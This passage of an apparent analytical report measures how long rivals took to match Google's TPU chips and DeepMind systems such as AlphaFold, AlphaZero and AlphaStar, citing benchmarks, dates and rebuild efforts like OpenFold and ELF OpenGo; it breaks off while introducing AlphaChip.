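Some of this advantage came from the conditions of the test. Google's services had to answer quickly. On one network, a 7-millisecond limit held the GPU to 37% of its maximum output and the TPU to 80%. The comparison also used floating-point results for the Intel processor on all six networks. If 8-bit arithmetic had helped the processor on every network as much as it did on the one the team tried, the TPU's advantage in performance per watt would have fallen from 41–83 times to 12–24 times. On one of the six networks, the TPU was no faster than the GPU.

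Nvidia also objected that Google had compared the TPU with older GPUs, according to Electronic Design's *Nvidia's Latest Chip Aims Five Thousand Cores at Deep Learning*. The Google team replied that newer ones weren't available when it installed the TPU in early 2015, and that faster memory would have tripled the TPU's speed. That is a fair defence of the design, but the newer chips matter more for measuring how quickly others caught up. Nvidia's P40 could do 47 trillion 8-bit operations a second at 250 watts, while the TPU was rated at 92 trillion and 75 watts. On these peak figures, the TPU was about 6.5 times as efficient as the P40. By the same crude calculation, it was about 66 times as efficient as the older K80, so Nvidia had closed much of the gap by the time Google published the comparison.

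### What rivals could learn at each step

While Google kept the TPU secret, outsiders could see only its results. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo ran on TPUs when it beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, but the audience could not have known that.

Google announced the chip on 18 May. Jouppi (2016), in *Google supercharges machine learning tasks with TPU custom chip*, claimed about ten times the machine-learning performance per watt. He explained that the chip needed fewer transistors because it tolerated less precise arithmetic. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, shared little more detail, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Google Has Built Its Own Custom Chip for AI Servers* (2016). Jouppi wouldn't disclose much about the chip's construction in an interview for TechRadar's *Google's Tensor Processing Unit explained*. Rivals now knew that such a chip was worth building and roughly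 how good it was, but had only a hint of how to build one.

The method became public on 5 April 2017, when Jouppi (2017) announced the technical paper in *Quantifying the performance of the TPU, our first machine learning chip*. The paper gives the sizes of the grid and the memories, the main instructions, the bottlenecks and the changes that would have improved the chip most. Google kept its prices secret and gave only an upper limit for the chip's area. The basic idea was old. Computer scientists had described systolic arrays by 1980, and engineers had been building special chips for neural networks for at least 25 years. But rivals now had evidence that the idea worked on the networks a large company ran.

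On 12 February 2018 Google began renting TPUs to the public, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google's TPU chips for AI are now available on its public cloud* (2018). A board with four second-generation chips cost $6.50 an hour. Anyone could measure how fast their own neural networks ran on them, although AnandTech's *Google Announces Cloud TPU v2 Beta Availability for Google Cloud Platform* (2018) notes that the early software restricted several common types of network. Renting a TPU didn't show a competitor how to manufacture one or write its software.

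Google held back some features for much longer. The second TPU, installed in 2017, contained small extra processors called SparseCores, which look up entries in the very large tables that recommendation systems use. Google first described them in April 2023, in a paper on the fourth generation, *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023). Outsiders could start copying the idea only then, nearly six years after Google began using it. *TPU v4* says that Google usually publishes after a chip has been in service for some time, and that it might have had to release details much earlier if it had been selling chips.

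### From one chip to thousands

Google revealed its second TPU in May 2017. It could train networks as well as run them, and Google designed it to work in groups. According to Google, a board of four chips could do 180 trillion floating-point operations a second, and a pod of 64 boards could do 11.5 quadrillion. Training a large translation model had taken a day on 32 of the best commercial GPUs, but took an afternoon on an eighth of a pod.

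According to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026), the pods then grew from 256 chips to 9,216 in 2025 with Ironwood, the seventh generation. The paper reports that a pod's peak speed rose 3,600-fold, because each chip became 100 times as fast and a pod held 36 times as many. But the factor of 100 compares 16-bit arithmetic in 2017 with 8-bit arithmetic in 2025. With 16-bit arithmetic in both years, the chip became about 50 times as fast and the pod about 1,800 times as fast.

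In a large pod, failures become a serious problem. The fourth-generation pod had 4,096 chips attached to 1,024 ordinary host computers. If each host works 99.9% of the time and failures are independent, the chance that all of them are working at a given moment is 0.999^1024, or about 36%. If each works 99% of the time, the chance is about 1 in 30,000, so a job that needs every chip in the pod would hardly ever run.

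Google's solution was the optical circuit switch, a box of tiny mirrors that steer light from one fibre to another. The chips sit in blocks of 64, with copper cables inside each block and optical links between blocks. When a block fails, the mirrors connect a spare one in its place. The switches also let Google use each block as soon as technicians had installed and tested it, whereas a third-generation pod could not be used until all 1,024 chips and their cables were ready. Jouppi and colleagues report in *TPU v4* that all the optical equipment accounted for less than 5% of the machine's cost and 3% of its power.

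Software made a large difference too. Programmers have to divide a large model among the chips and choose how to connect them. On the same 512 chips, an automated search found an arrangement for one language model that ran 2.3 times as fast as a novice's. For training GPT-3, it found one that ran 1.2 times as fast as an expert's. A follower with identical chips could therefore have got much less performance from them. Since the second generation, Google has also used the same compiler framework, XLA, to turn programmers' code into instructions for the chip, so much of the work on one generation carries over to the next.

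All this was easier to justify because Google was its own customer. By 2022 it did more than 90% of its training on TPUs. Designing and installing a new generation takes two or three years, and the mix of models the chips run can change a lot in that time. Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, fell from 29% of the TPU workload in 2016 to 2% of training in 2022. Transformers, which underlie modern language models, rose to 57% of training in 2022 and 74% in 2026. Google's chip designers could see these changes inside their own company, and its programmers could prepare software before a chip was released.

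Google's per-chip lead over Nvidia had nevertheless become small. TPU v4 and Nvidia's A100 both entered service in 2020 and used the same generation of manufacturing technology. In systems of similar size, TPU v4 was 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast, and the A100 used 1.3 to 1.9 times as much power. These margins were far smaller than the factor of 15 over the K80. The largest A100 system in the comparison had 4,216 chips, slightly more than Google's, so rivals could also match the size of a pod.

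The optical switches are also less of a barrier to rivals than they look. The TPU v4 team estimated that a more conventional network might slow training by as little as 10%, though it would cost more, use more power and handle failures less well. In 2026, Jouppi and colleagues named six TPU design choices that later AI chips shared, including systolic arrays, low-precision arithmetic and fast links between chips. They believed only the optical switches and SparseCores remained unique to Google. Other companies managed without either. Meta, for example, trained very large recommendation models on 128 GPUs with specialised software.

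### The rivals' programmes

Microsoft initially kept pace with Google. It published the idea behind its Catapult project in 2014 and put the project's reprogrammable chips into data centres in 2015, at about the same time as Google introduced the first TPU. Engineers can change the circuits of these chips after manufacture. Google had also started with reprogrammable chips but found them uncompetitive with GPUs. Catapult's chips had 3,926 multipliers, compared with the TPU's 65,536, and users had to write long programs in a hardware-design language to get the best performance out of them.

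According to a 2026 paper by Jouppi and colleagues, the TPU inspired Intel to spend billions of dollars on two start-ups, Nervana and Movidius, within four months of Google's announcement, and investors put $1.5 billion into 45 chip start-ups over 18 months. Google's engineers aren't neutral judges of their own influence, and large acquisitions often take months to negotiate, so some of this would probably have happened anyway. Intel's purchases didn't lead to quick success. It stopped developing Nervana's chips in 2020 after buying another start-up, Habana.

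Amazon made the steadiest progress. It announced an inference chip, Inferentia, in November 2018 and offered it to cloud customers in December 2019. It announced a training chip, Trainium, in December 2020, but customers couldn't rent it until October 2022. The second version, Trainium2, became generally available in December 2024, and the third a year later. In October 2025 Amazon said it had nearly half a million Trainium2 chips running in a project for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

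Microsoft announced its Maia 100 chip in November 2023 and planned to start using it early the next year. Its successor slipped from 2025 to January 2026. Meta gave up on an early inference chip in 2022 and ordered GPUs. It introduced a new design, MTIA, in May 2023. In April 2024, it said a second version was running in its data centres, where it helped choose posts and advertisements for users.

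Tesla had the most trouble. It presented Dojo, a computer built from its own chips to train its driving software, in August 2021 and began production in July 2023. In August 2025 it broke up the Dojo team, and Elon Musk called the next version of the design a dead end. In January 2026 he said that work on a third version would restart.

American export controls restricted both Huawei's access to foreign factories and its Chinese customers' access to Nvidia's best chips. Those customers therefore had a much stronger reason than Amazon's to use a local product, even if it was worse. Huawei launched the Ascend 910, a training chip, in August 2019. In April 2021 a Chinese team published PanGu-α, a language model with 200 billion parameters trained on 2,048 of these chips.

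OpenAI was the last to show a chip. On 24 June 2026, OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom presented Jalapeño, an inference chip that they said had gone from design to production in nine months with help from OpenAI's models. They planned to install it on a gigawatt scale. OpenAI said that early tests showed much better performance per watt than the best current chips. However, Shilov (2026), in *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*, pointed out that the companies disclosed few details. Until the chip is in wide use, there is no good way to judge whether it matches a current TPU.

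Google also kept changing the TPU, so a rival that matched the 2016 chip would be ten years behind the versions announced in 2026. Ironwood went on general release in late 2025, and Google then split the eighth generation into separate chips for training and inference, according to the survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). On 9 November 2026, Vahdat (2026) announced two more versions in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*. The 8i Max puts two chips in one package for text-heavy tasks, and the 8tx uses AMD host processors instead of Arm ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security*.

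### Four ways to count the lag

Rivals took anywhere from no time to more than ten years to catch up, depending on what they had to match.

| What the follower had to match | Google's date | Followers' dates, with lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| A chip with a dedicated matrix unit | May 2016 | Nvidia, May 2017 (12) |
| An in-house AI chip in service | May 2016 | Amazon, Dec 2019 (43); Meta, by Apr 2024 (95 or less); OpenAI, not yet in June 2026 (over 121) |
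| A leading language model trained on in-house chips | Apr 2022 (PaLM) | Amazon with Anthropic, by Oct 2025 (42 or less) |
| A very large supply of chips to an outside AI laboratory | Oct 2025 | Amazon, Oct 2025 (0) |

Nvidia's 12 months runs from Google's announcement of the TPU to Nvidia's announcement of the V100, a GPU with special units for multiplying matrices, the tables of numbers in which a network's weights are arranged. Customers had to wait a few months more, since TOP500's *NVIDIA Raises Performance Bar with Volta GPU* gave the third quarter of 2017 as the expected date for the first deliveries. The two companies most likely saw the same need and worked on it in parallel, so the 12 months is a poor measure of how long imitation took. NVIDIA (2017) said that thousands of its engineers had spent more than three years on the V100's design, so they had begun at least two years before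 Google announced the TPU. They may have added the matrix units later, but they can't have designed a whole chip in the five weeks between Google's technical paper and the V100's announcement.

Nvidia's solution was also different. Each of the V100's 640 Tensor Cores multiplies blocks of 4 by 4 numbers, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Volta Unveiled*. A smaller block means more memory reads, because the chip uses each number fewer times after fetching it. The V100 still matched the TPU, with a peak of 120 trillion operations a second, compared with 46 trillion for one second-generation TPU chip, which Google revealed in the same month.

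The second row is the strongest evidence that rivals were slow to imitate Google. Amazon was more than three and a half years behind Google's announcement, and Meta was nearly eight years behind. Google's actual head start was about a year longer.

PaLM is a reasonable starting point for the third row. It had 540 billion parameters, was among the strongest models of its time, and was trained on Google's TPU v4. But Google had also trained BERT, an influential language model, on TPUs in October 2018, and starting there would double Amazon's lag to 84 months. By parameter count alone, PanGu-α, which was trained on Huawei's chips, matched GPT-3 a year before PaLM existed, but it was trained on much less text, so it probably wasn't as good. Anthropic also uses chips from several makers, and outsiders can't tell how much of any Claude model's training ran on Amazon's.

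Google followed Nvidia in selling to other AI companies, most of which Nvidia had supplied for years. When the paper *TPU v4* appeared in 2023, Google had dozens of fourth-generation supercomputers but offered only eight to outside customers. Its largest known TPU deal came in October 2025, when Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of the chips. Amazon's huge system for Anthropic started up the same month. By November 2026 Google had nearly 100 TPU customers, Vahdat reports, and had begun to let them install the chips in their own data centres. The technology was ready long before Google tried to sell it widely, so the delay was due more to business than to engineering.

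### Did rivals need their own chips?

Companies that can buy good chips have less reason to design their own. In May 2016, TOP500 (2016) called a custom processor an "unaffordable luxury" for the vast majority of organisations, because even a simple one typically costs tens of millions of dollars to develop. If a design costs $50 million and saves $1,000 on each chip the company would otherwise buy, it pays for itself only after 50,000 chips. Unlike most companies in 2016, Google could expect to use that many.

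Google's own history supports this explanation. It had considered special hardware for seven years before voice search made the need urgent, and even then it bought GPUs for training. When Nvidia launched the V100, Google praised it in the press release, as did Amazon, Microsoft, Facebook, Baidu and Tencent. Those five companies are unlikely to have felt helpless without a TPU.

OpenAI's Jalapeño appeared 121 months after Google's announcement, but OpenAI says development took only nine. Even if another year or two of planning came first, here too most of the ten years passed before the company seriously tried. OpenAI also had advantages that Google lacked in 2014, such as Broadcom's experience and AI models that could help with the design. Its nine months from design to production aren't directly comparable to Google's 15 months, because Google counted until the chips were working in its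 data centres.

Lack of need doesn't fully explain the delay, because many companies that did try ran into trouble. Intel, Meta and Tesla all dropped designs after spending heavily on them, and Microsoft's second chip was late. The British start-up Graphcore is an even clearer example, since AI chips were its whole business. Its chip had a peak speed only 9% below that of TPU v4 and used the same generation of manufacturing technology. Yet Jouppi and colleagues found that TPU v4 was more than four times as fast on two standard training tests with systems of equal size. They took these figures from published benchmark results, so Graphcore had been free to present its hardware at its best. Followers could evidently build fast multipliers long before they had the right memory, links and software to keep them busy.

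The objection therefore holds for most of the waiting time, but it wrongly implies that the work was easy. Many companies wanted their own chip only once they were buying GPUs in enormous numbers, and even then they could lose several years to failed designs. On the broader measure of reaching the same performance by any method, the TPU is barely a slow case. By 2020, a laboratory with enough A100s could train almost anything Google could train on TPUs, but it had to pay Nvidia's prices and wait for Nvidia to deliver.

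## Attempts to rebuild DeepMind's systems

DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, has built several famous systems that did not require a fleet or a chip factory, including AlphaFold and AlphaZero. In principle, anyone with enough computers, data and skill could have built equivalents, and many groups have tried.

### AlphaFold 2

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Measuring this shape in the laboratory can take months or years, so biologists have long wanted to predict it from the protein's amino acid sequence. Since 1994, a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has tested predictors every two years on proteins whose shapes experimenters have worked out but not yet published.

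CASP's main score is the global distance test. The assessors lay the predicted structure over the real one and calculate the percentages of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The score is the average of these four percentages, so a prediction with 60%, 80%, 95% and 100% of its amino acids within those distances scores 83.75.

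The organisers of CASP14 announced the results on 30 November 2020. AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4, and a score of about 90 was generally thought to be as good as a laboratory measurement. Its median error along the protein's backbone was just under 1 ångström, compared with 2.8 for the next best method.

AlphaFold 2 first searches databases for related proteins, mostly from other species, and lines up their sequences in a multiple sequence alignment. If two positions tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one has to suit the other. A neural network passes information back and forth between this alignment and a table of all pairs of positions, then places each amino acid in space. AlphaFold 2 runs the result through the network several more times to refine it.

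DeepMind outlined the ideas behind AlphaFold 2 in a talk at the CASP meeting but didn't publish the paper and code until 15 July 2021. In the meantime, Minkyung Baek, David Baker and colleagues at the University of Washington built RoseTTAFold from that outline and their own ideas, and posted a preprint in June 2021. RoseTTAFold was clearly better than any other system outside DeepMind, and its accuracy approached that of AlphaFold 2.

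OpenFold, a project led from Columbia University, set itself a stricter target. It copied AlphaFold 2's design exactly and trained the network from scratch. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2022), in *OpenFold*, reported in November 2022 that it fully matched the original's accuracy. Counted in months, the two followers' lags were:

| Clock starts at | RoseTTAFold, close to AlphaFold 2 (Jun 2021) | OpenFold, equal to AlphaFold 2 (Nov 2022) |
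|---|---|---|
| CASP14 results (Nov 2020) | 7 | 24 |
| AlphaFold 2's paper and code (Jul 2021) | already done | 16 |

The seven-month figure better measures how long DeepMind was far ahead of everyone else, while the two-year figure better measures how long outsiders took to match AlphaFold 2. OpenFold may not have been the first to match it, though. The Chinese company DP Technology reported in August 2022 that Uni-Fold, its own retrained version, was at least as accurate as AlphaFold 2, which would make the lag 21 months.

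Biologists also did not have to go the full two years without the capability. They could download AlphaFold 2 itself from July 2021, so most had no reason to build another. Nobody knows how long rivals would have taken to match AlphaFold 2 if DeepMind had published nothing.

### What OpenFold had to reconstruct

DeepMind released the code for running AlphaFold 2 and the trained weights, but not the code for training it or the alignments used in training. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) explain that without the training code, other researchers couldn't study how the network learned or adapt it to new tasks. DeepMind itself retrained AlphaFold 2 on groups of proteins to make AlphaFold-Multimer, then the best model for predicting how proteins fit together.

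The released code still helped the OpenFold team a great deal, because they could run DeepMind's program alongside their own and check that each part gave nearly the same numbers. According to OpenFold's documentation, the team followed the code where it disagreed with the paper, while builders who had only the paper would have had to guess.

The OpenFold team started from about 15 million alignments and filtered them down to 270,262, whereas DeepMind had reported 355,993 from the same database. Ahdritz and colleagues suspect the difference came from an ambiguous description of the first filtering step. The smaller set doesn't seem to have hurt the final accuracy. The team later released about 400,000 alignments, so nobody else has to repeat the work.

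The experimental structures were public. About 132,000 distinct ones came from the Protein Data Bank, an archive that MIT News describes as the work of thousands of biologists over 70 years. Producing these structures had cost far more than training the network, but any rival could use them for free.

Experimental structures made up only about a quarter of the training examples, and the rest were predictions. DeepMind had trained a network on the experimental structures and used it to predict the shapes of many other proteins. OpenFold instead used predictions from AlphaFold 2, which was possible only because DeepMind had released the weights. OpenFold was therefore not a wholly independent rebuild, since it relied on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

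The main training run used 44 Nvidia A100 GPUs for about 47 days, or about 50,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $100,000, which is a lot for a university laboratory but trivial for a large company. Several organisations supplied computing time. The network reached about 90% of its final accuracy in the first 1,500 GPU-hours, or 3% of the total.

In some of the team's runs, the network also got stuck at a very low accuracy for thousands of steps. The cause seemed to be a rule that capped the measured error for every protein in 90% of training batches. Early in training, the errors are so large that the network learns almost nothing from a capped batch. Ahdritz and colleagues instead capped the error for about 90% of the proteins within each batch. Under the original rule, two of five test runs learned quickly, two learned late and one never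 did, while all 15 runs under the new rule learned quickly. The team still doesn't know whether the instability came from a mistake in its own code or from DeepMind's method.

Other mistakes were found only after the main run, when it was too expensive to start again. During the longest phase of training, one bug removed part of the input from most of the examples. OpenFold still matched AlphaFold 2 overall. On 90 protein domains from the next CASP contest, in 2022, the 95% confidence interval for its mean score was 68.6 to 78.8, compared with 69.7 to 79.2 for AlphaFold 2. OpenFold did at least as well on exactly half of the domains. It was weaker on some tasks that rely on the input the bug had removed.

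### Training on less data

Once the OpenFold team had a working copy of AlphaFold 2, it could test whether the system needed so many structures to train on. The team trained new versions on random samples of the experimental data, without AlphaFold 2's predictions, and scored them with lDDT, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well a prediction reproduces the distances between nearby atoms.

Trained on 10,000 protein chains, or 7.6% of the data, the network scored over 0.81, while a version trained on all the data peaked at 0.83. Trained on only 1,000 chains, it scored 0.64. The first AlphaFold, which was trained on more than 100,000 chains and won CASP13 in 2018, had a median score of 0.62 in that competition. The 0.64 and 0.62 come from different test proteins, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that AlphaFold 2's advantage came mainly from its design.

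The team then removed whole families of shapes from the training data. Proteins contain coils called helices and flat strands that line up into sheets. A version trained almost entirely on proteins made of helices scored 0.69 on the ordinary test set, and one trained mainly on sheets scored 0.71. The network could not have memorised shapes it had hardly been trained on, so it had evidently learned local patterns that recur in many proteins.

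The evidence from these tests is limited, because the short runs didn't learn the rarer structures or the fine physical detail, and every version still had the alignments, which contain a lot of information about shape. But for proteins of this kind, a follower with the design could have come close using much less data than DeepMind did. The design was the main thing outsiders lacked in November 2020, and they got its outline within days and the rest within eight months.

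### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including drugs, DNA and antibodies. DeepMind built it with Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. *Nature* published the paper on 8 May 2024 without the code, and outsiders could use the model only through a restricted website. After protests from academics, Google released the code in November 2024 for non-commercial use, according to *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026). Users are also barred from training other models on AlphaFold 3's predictions, so rivals could not use the shortcut that had helped OpenFold.

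Other groups still built their own versions of AlphaFold 3 quickly. Baidu described one, HelixFold3, in August 2024, and the start-up Chai Discovery followed with Chai-1 by October. Boltz-1, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took four months to build and came out in November, so most of the work came before Google released AlphaFold 3's code. Jeremy Wohlwend, one of Boltz-1's developers, told MIT News that cleaning up the Protein Data Bank's inconsistent records had given him "a lot of long nights" and required domain knowledge, with no shortcuts. His team reported that the model was as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a diverse set of structures.

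Antibodies show why the lag should be measured beyond this six-month point. An antibody is a protein that the immune system makes to bind to a particular target, and many modern drugs are antibodies. Alignments help little in predicting how an antibody and its target fit together, because the body develops its antibodies within a single lifetime, so they don't evolve alongside their targets across many species.

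Antibody complexes were also where AlphaFold 3 had improved most. *Exploring AlphaFold 3 for CD47 Antibody-Antigen Binding Affinity* (2025) gives its accuracy on them as 62.9, up from 29.6 for AlphaFold-Multimer. For protein complexes in general, accuracy rose only from 67.5 to 76.6. A rival system could therefore score nearly as well as AlphaFold 3 on an average over many proteins while missing most of the improvement.

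*Evaluating Deep Learning Based Structure Prediction Methods on Antibody-Antigen Complexes*, an independent study from 2025, ranked AlphaFold 3 above Boltz-1 and Chai-1. *Boltz-2*, published in June 2025, reported that Boltz-1's successor had narrowed the gap with AlphaFold 3 on antibodies but not closed it.

The OpenFold group also began rebuilding AlphaFold 3, and the OpenFold Consortium released a preview in October 2025. The OpenFold3 Team's *OpenFold3-preview2 Technical Report* describes the next version, which the team trained on 256 Nvidia H100 GPUs. To recreate one of DeepMind's training sets, the team predicted two structures for each of 13 million proteins. It also had to fix several bugs in its first preview, including one in which the program multiplied the identification numbers of two chains instead of checking whether they were the same.

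This second preview roughly equalled AlphaFold 3 on single proteins but trailed it on drug molecules and antibodies. Models of this kind generate many possible structures for each target and rank them by their own estimates of accuracy. The preview trailed partly because it often generated a good structure but failed to rank it first. On drug molecules, the gap to AlphaFold 3 was smaller when testers used the true structure to pick the best candidate than when they relied on the model's ranking.

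The OpenFold3 team concluded that no rebuild had fully matched AlphaFold 3 on every type of molecule. This contradicted the developers of ByteDance's rebuild, Protenix, who say that Protenix-v1, released in early 2026, was the first fully open model to outperform AlphaFold 3 across diverse tests with the same training cut-off, model size and computing budget for predictions. In the OpenFold3 team's tests, Protenix-v1 still fell short of AlphaFold 3 on antibodies when both models could generate candidates from up to 1,000 random starts. In March 2026 the OpenFold Consortium named antibodies as a major priority for the year, and OpenFold's project page still listed full parity with AlphaFold 3 as future work.

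A few months later, several new models outperformed AlphaFold 3 on antibodies. Biohub (2026), a research organisation, released ESMFold2 on 27 May, and ByteDance's Protenix-v2 and Aureka AI Research's OpenDDE came out at around the same time. Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* explains that its writer was sceptical at first because many developers had claimed to match AlphaFold 3 over the previous year, and a good number of the models had then done worse in independent tests. Tamarind, whose platform runs such models, says that its own tests confirmed the results this time.

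Ramon, Cheruku and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Beyond AlphaFold 3*. They tested five models on the same 200 antibody complexes and scored the results with DockQ, which measures how accurately a model has placed the antibody against its target on a scale from 0 to 1. A score above 0.23 counts as acceptable.

| Model | Acceptable or better | Median DockQ |
|---|---|---|
| OpenDDE | 64.0% | 0.61 |
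| Protenix-v2 | 60.5% | 0.52 |
| ESMFold2 | 54.0% | 0.46 |
| AlphaFold 3 | 53.5% | 0.39 |
| ESMFold2-fast | 50.0% | 0.23 |

OpenDDE predicted 128 complexes correctly and AlphaFold 3 predicted 107, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). Protenix-v2's lead over AlphaFold 3 was only just statistically significant, and ESMFold2 was about level with AlphaFold 3. All five models were trained on experimental structures released by 30 September 2021, so newer structures don't explain the leads over AlphaFold 3.

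OpenDDE is also weak at recognizing false antibody-target pairs, which these scores don't measure. When Ramon and colleagues paired antibodies with the wrong targets and altered the amino acids where the two touch, OpenDDE still gave many of the false pairs fairly high confidence scores. Protenix-v2 was good at rejecting them, so it might be a better choice for a drug designer who wants to know whether an antibody binds at all.

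Outsiders overtook AlphaFold 3 on antibodies by July 2026, no more than 26 months after its publication. It is less clear when a single outside model matched it on proteins, drug molecules and antibodies together. Protenix-v1's developers say their model did so after about 21 months, but the OpenFold3 team's tests don't support that claim, and the independent test in November covered only antibodies. Outsiders produced an imitation of AlphaFold 3 sooner than they had of AlphaFold 2, but took at least as long to match its performance. This time they had a full paper from the first day, but they had to match the original on many kinds of molecule and couldn't train on its predictions.

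### Isomorphic Labs' unpublished successor

By then the leader, Isomorphic Labs, had moved on to a newer drug-design system called IsoDDE, which it announced on 10 February 2026 (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest part of a test with unfamiliar drug molecules, and it made 2.3 times as many high-quality predictions (DockQ above 0.8) on a set of 334 new antibody complexes. It also estimates how tightly a drug will bind to a protein and finds places on the protein where a drug might attach.

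Isomorphic's 27-page report on IsoDDE gives results but hardly any detail about the method. Mohammed AlQuraishi, who leads the OpenFold work, called IsoDDE a major advance in Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’*, but said "we know nothing of the details". Isomorphic's president, Max Jaderberg, said the models behind IsoDDE were profoundly different from other efforts and that the company had no plans to explain them.

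Rivals disagreed about how important private data was to Isomorphic's success. Diego del Alamo of Takeda Pharmaceuticals pointed out that Isomorphic had sought access to drug companies' private structures, so nobody outside the company could tell how much the extra data had helped. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, thought private data wasn't essential, because his own team was still making gains with public data.

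OpenDDE gives Corso some support. In July, five months after Isomorphic's announcement, the OpenDDE Project (2026) reported accuracy at IsoDDE's level in *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine*. The project used structures and sequences from public sources, a much wider network than AlphaFold 3's and 400 GPUs. The extra width made each step in the main part of the network take about nine times as much computation.

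The claim of equality is too strong, though. OpenDDE falls below IsoDDE in the same paper's chart of antibody accuracy against the amount of training, and the text beside the chart mentions a "remaining gap". The detailed comparisons are also about antibodies, which are only part of what IsoDDE does.

On 10 November the Chinese start-up SimpleX released a preview of Tetra-1, a language model that works out protein structures as part of its reasoning. According to 机器之心, a Chinese technology site, Tetra-1 beat both AlphaFold 3 and IsoDDE in public tests of unfamiliar structures and complexes of several molecules. If that holds up, the lag behind IsoDDE on those tests is nine months. But outsiders can't run IsoDDE, so they can compare their models only with the figures Isomorphic chose to publish. Isomorphic also says it already has other versions.

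### Rebuilding AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, had learned partly from 30 million positions in games between human experts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains how AlphaGo Zero learned without them in 2017. From the board position, a single neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. A search program uses this output to explore continuations and choose a better move than the network would alone. AlphaGo Zero plays many games against itself, and the network learns to predict the moves the search chose and who won.

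AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go. DeepMind reported in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) that AlphaZero won 60 of 100 games of Go against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. AlphaZero had played 21 million games of Go against itself on 5,000 of Google's first-generation TPUs.

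DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero's method but not its code or trained network, and most outsiders had far too little computing power to repeat the training. Gian-Carlo Pascutto, a Belgian programmer, started an open version called Leela Zero. He estimated that recomputing AlphaGo Zero's weights on ordinary hardware would take about 1,700 years, and he asked volunteers to lend their computers. *Learning to Play* (2026), a survey of the field, also lists PhoenixGo, a strong program that the Chinese company Tencent based on AlphaGo Zero's design.

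Facebook had enough hardware to rebuild DeepMind's system alone. It released ELF OpenGo in May 2018, seven months after DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero. The program reached superhuman strength after two weeks of training on 2,000 GPUs, according to *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020). It won all 20 of its games against top professionals. For their full 2019 paper, Yuandong Tian and colleagues at Facebook trained another version, which played about 20 million games against itself.

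Tian and colleagues' ELF OpenGo showed that others could use DeepMind's method to build a superhuman player, but its strength relative to AlphaZero remains unknown. DeepMind's papers had left out some settings, including the constant that controls how readily the search tries unfamiliar moves, so the Facebook team had to find values that worked. The team also couldn't play a match against AlphaZero, because DeepMind hadn't released it.

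The computing needed then fell quickly. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes KataGo, which overtook ELF OpenGo's final network after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs. That is less than 570 GPU-days, about a fiftieth of the 28,000 that ELF OpenGo used in two weeks on 2,000 GPUs. In two 400-game matches on equal hardware, KataGo won 246 and 254 games. A small group in 2017 would have needed hundreds of volunteers to follow DeepMind's work, but within a few years a single programmer could do it with some sponsorship.

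ELF OpenGo came seven months after AlphaGo Zero's method was published and 26 months after AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. It wasn't the first strong program to follow AlphaGo. Tencent's Fine Art won a major computer Go tournament in March 2017 and was beating professionals online.

### AlphaStar

StarCraft II is a war game in which players build bases and command armies in real time, and can't see most of what their opponents are doing. Each player chooses one of three species, called races, which need quite different tactics. In January 2019 DeepMind showed its program AlphaStar beating two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, each by five games to none. That version could play only one race, Protoss, but by October AlphaStar could play all three and ranked above 99.8% of active human players on the game's official server.

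The Chinese company inspir.ai came closest to matching the January demonstration. Its program beat professionals at a live event in mid-2020, about 17 months after AlphaStar, but it played only Terran, another of the three races. Tencent's TStarBot-X, described in November 2020, and SenseTime's later DI-star both concentrated on Zerg, the third. These teams each reached expert or near-professional strength with one race, not with all three in a single system. By the October standard, AlphaStar may still be unmatched after seven years.

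DeepMind's final system consisted of twelve programs that trained against one another for 44 days, each on 32 third-generation TPUs. If DeepMind counted each four-chip board as one TPU, as it usually did, the total was about 68,000 chip-days. That is more than twice the 28,000 GPU-days for ELF OpenGo, and the two kinds of chip had about the same peak speed. AlphaStar also needed thousands of ordinary processors to run the games. Computing on this scale was a serious obstacle for a start-up, and both inspir.ai and Tencent reported using much less than DeepMind.

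Facebook and Microsoft could each easily have paid to build an equal to AlphaStar, so cost can't explain why neither did. OpenAI was spending heavily on a different game, Dota 2, and beat the world champions in April 2019. After that, the leading laboratories turned to language models, and DeepMind largely stopped competing with human players. Being second at StarCraft offered little gain, and a program that plays it well has few other uses. The long delay is therefore weak evidence that AlphaStar was hard to match.

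### AlphaChip

AlphaChip is a Google system for laying out computer chips. Engineers designing a modern chip have to position many large blocks, such as memories, before they place millions of smaller parts. In June 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google wrote in *Nature* that their system could position the blocks in under six hours, and that its results equalled or beat those of human experts, who needed months. Google has used it on several generations of its TPU chips. Google named the system AlphaChip in 2024, after the company's AI laboratories merged to form Google DeepMind.

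The system treats layout as a game. It places one block at a time on a grid and gets a score at the end:

score = −(wire length + a × congestion + b × density)

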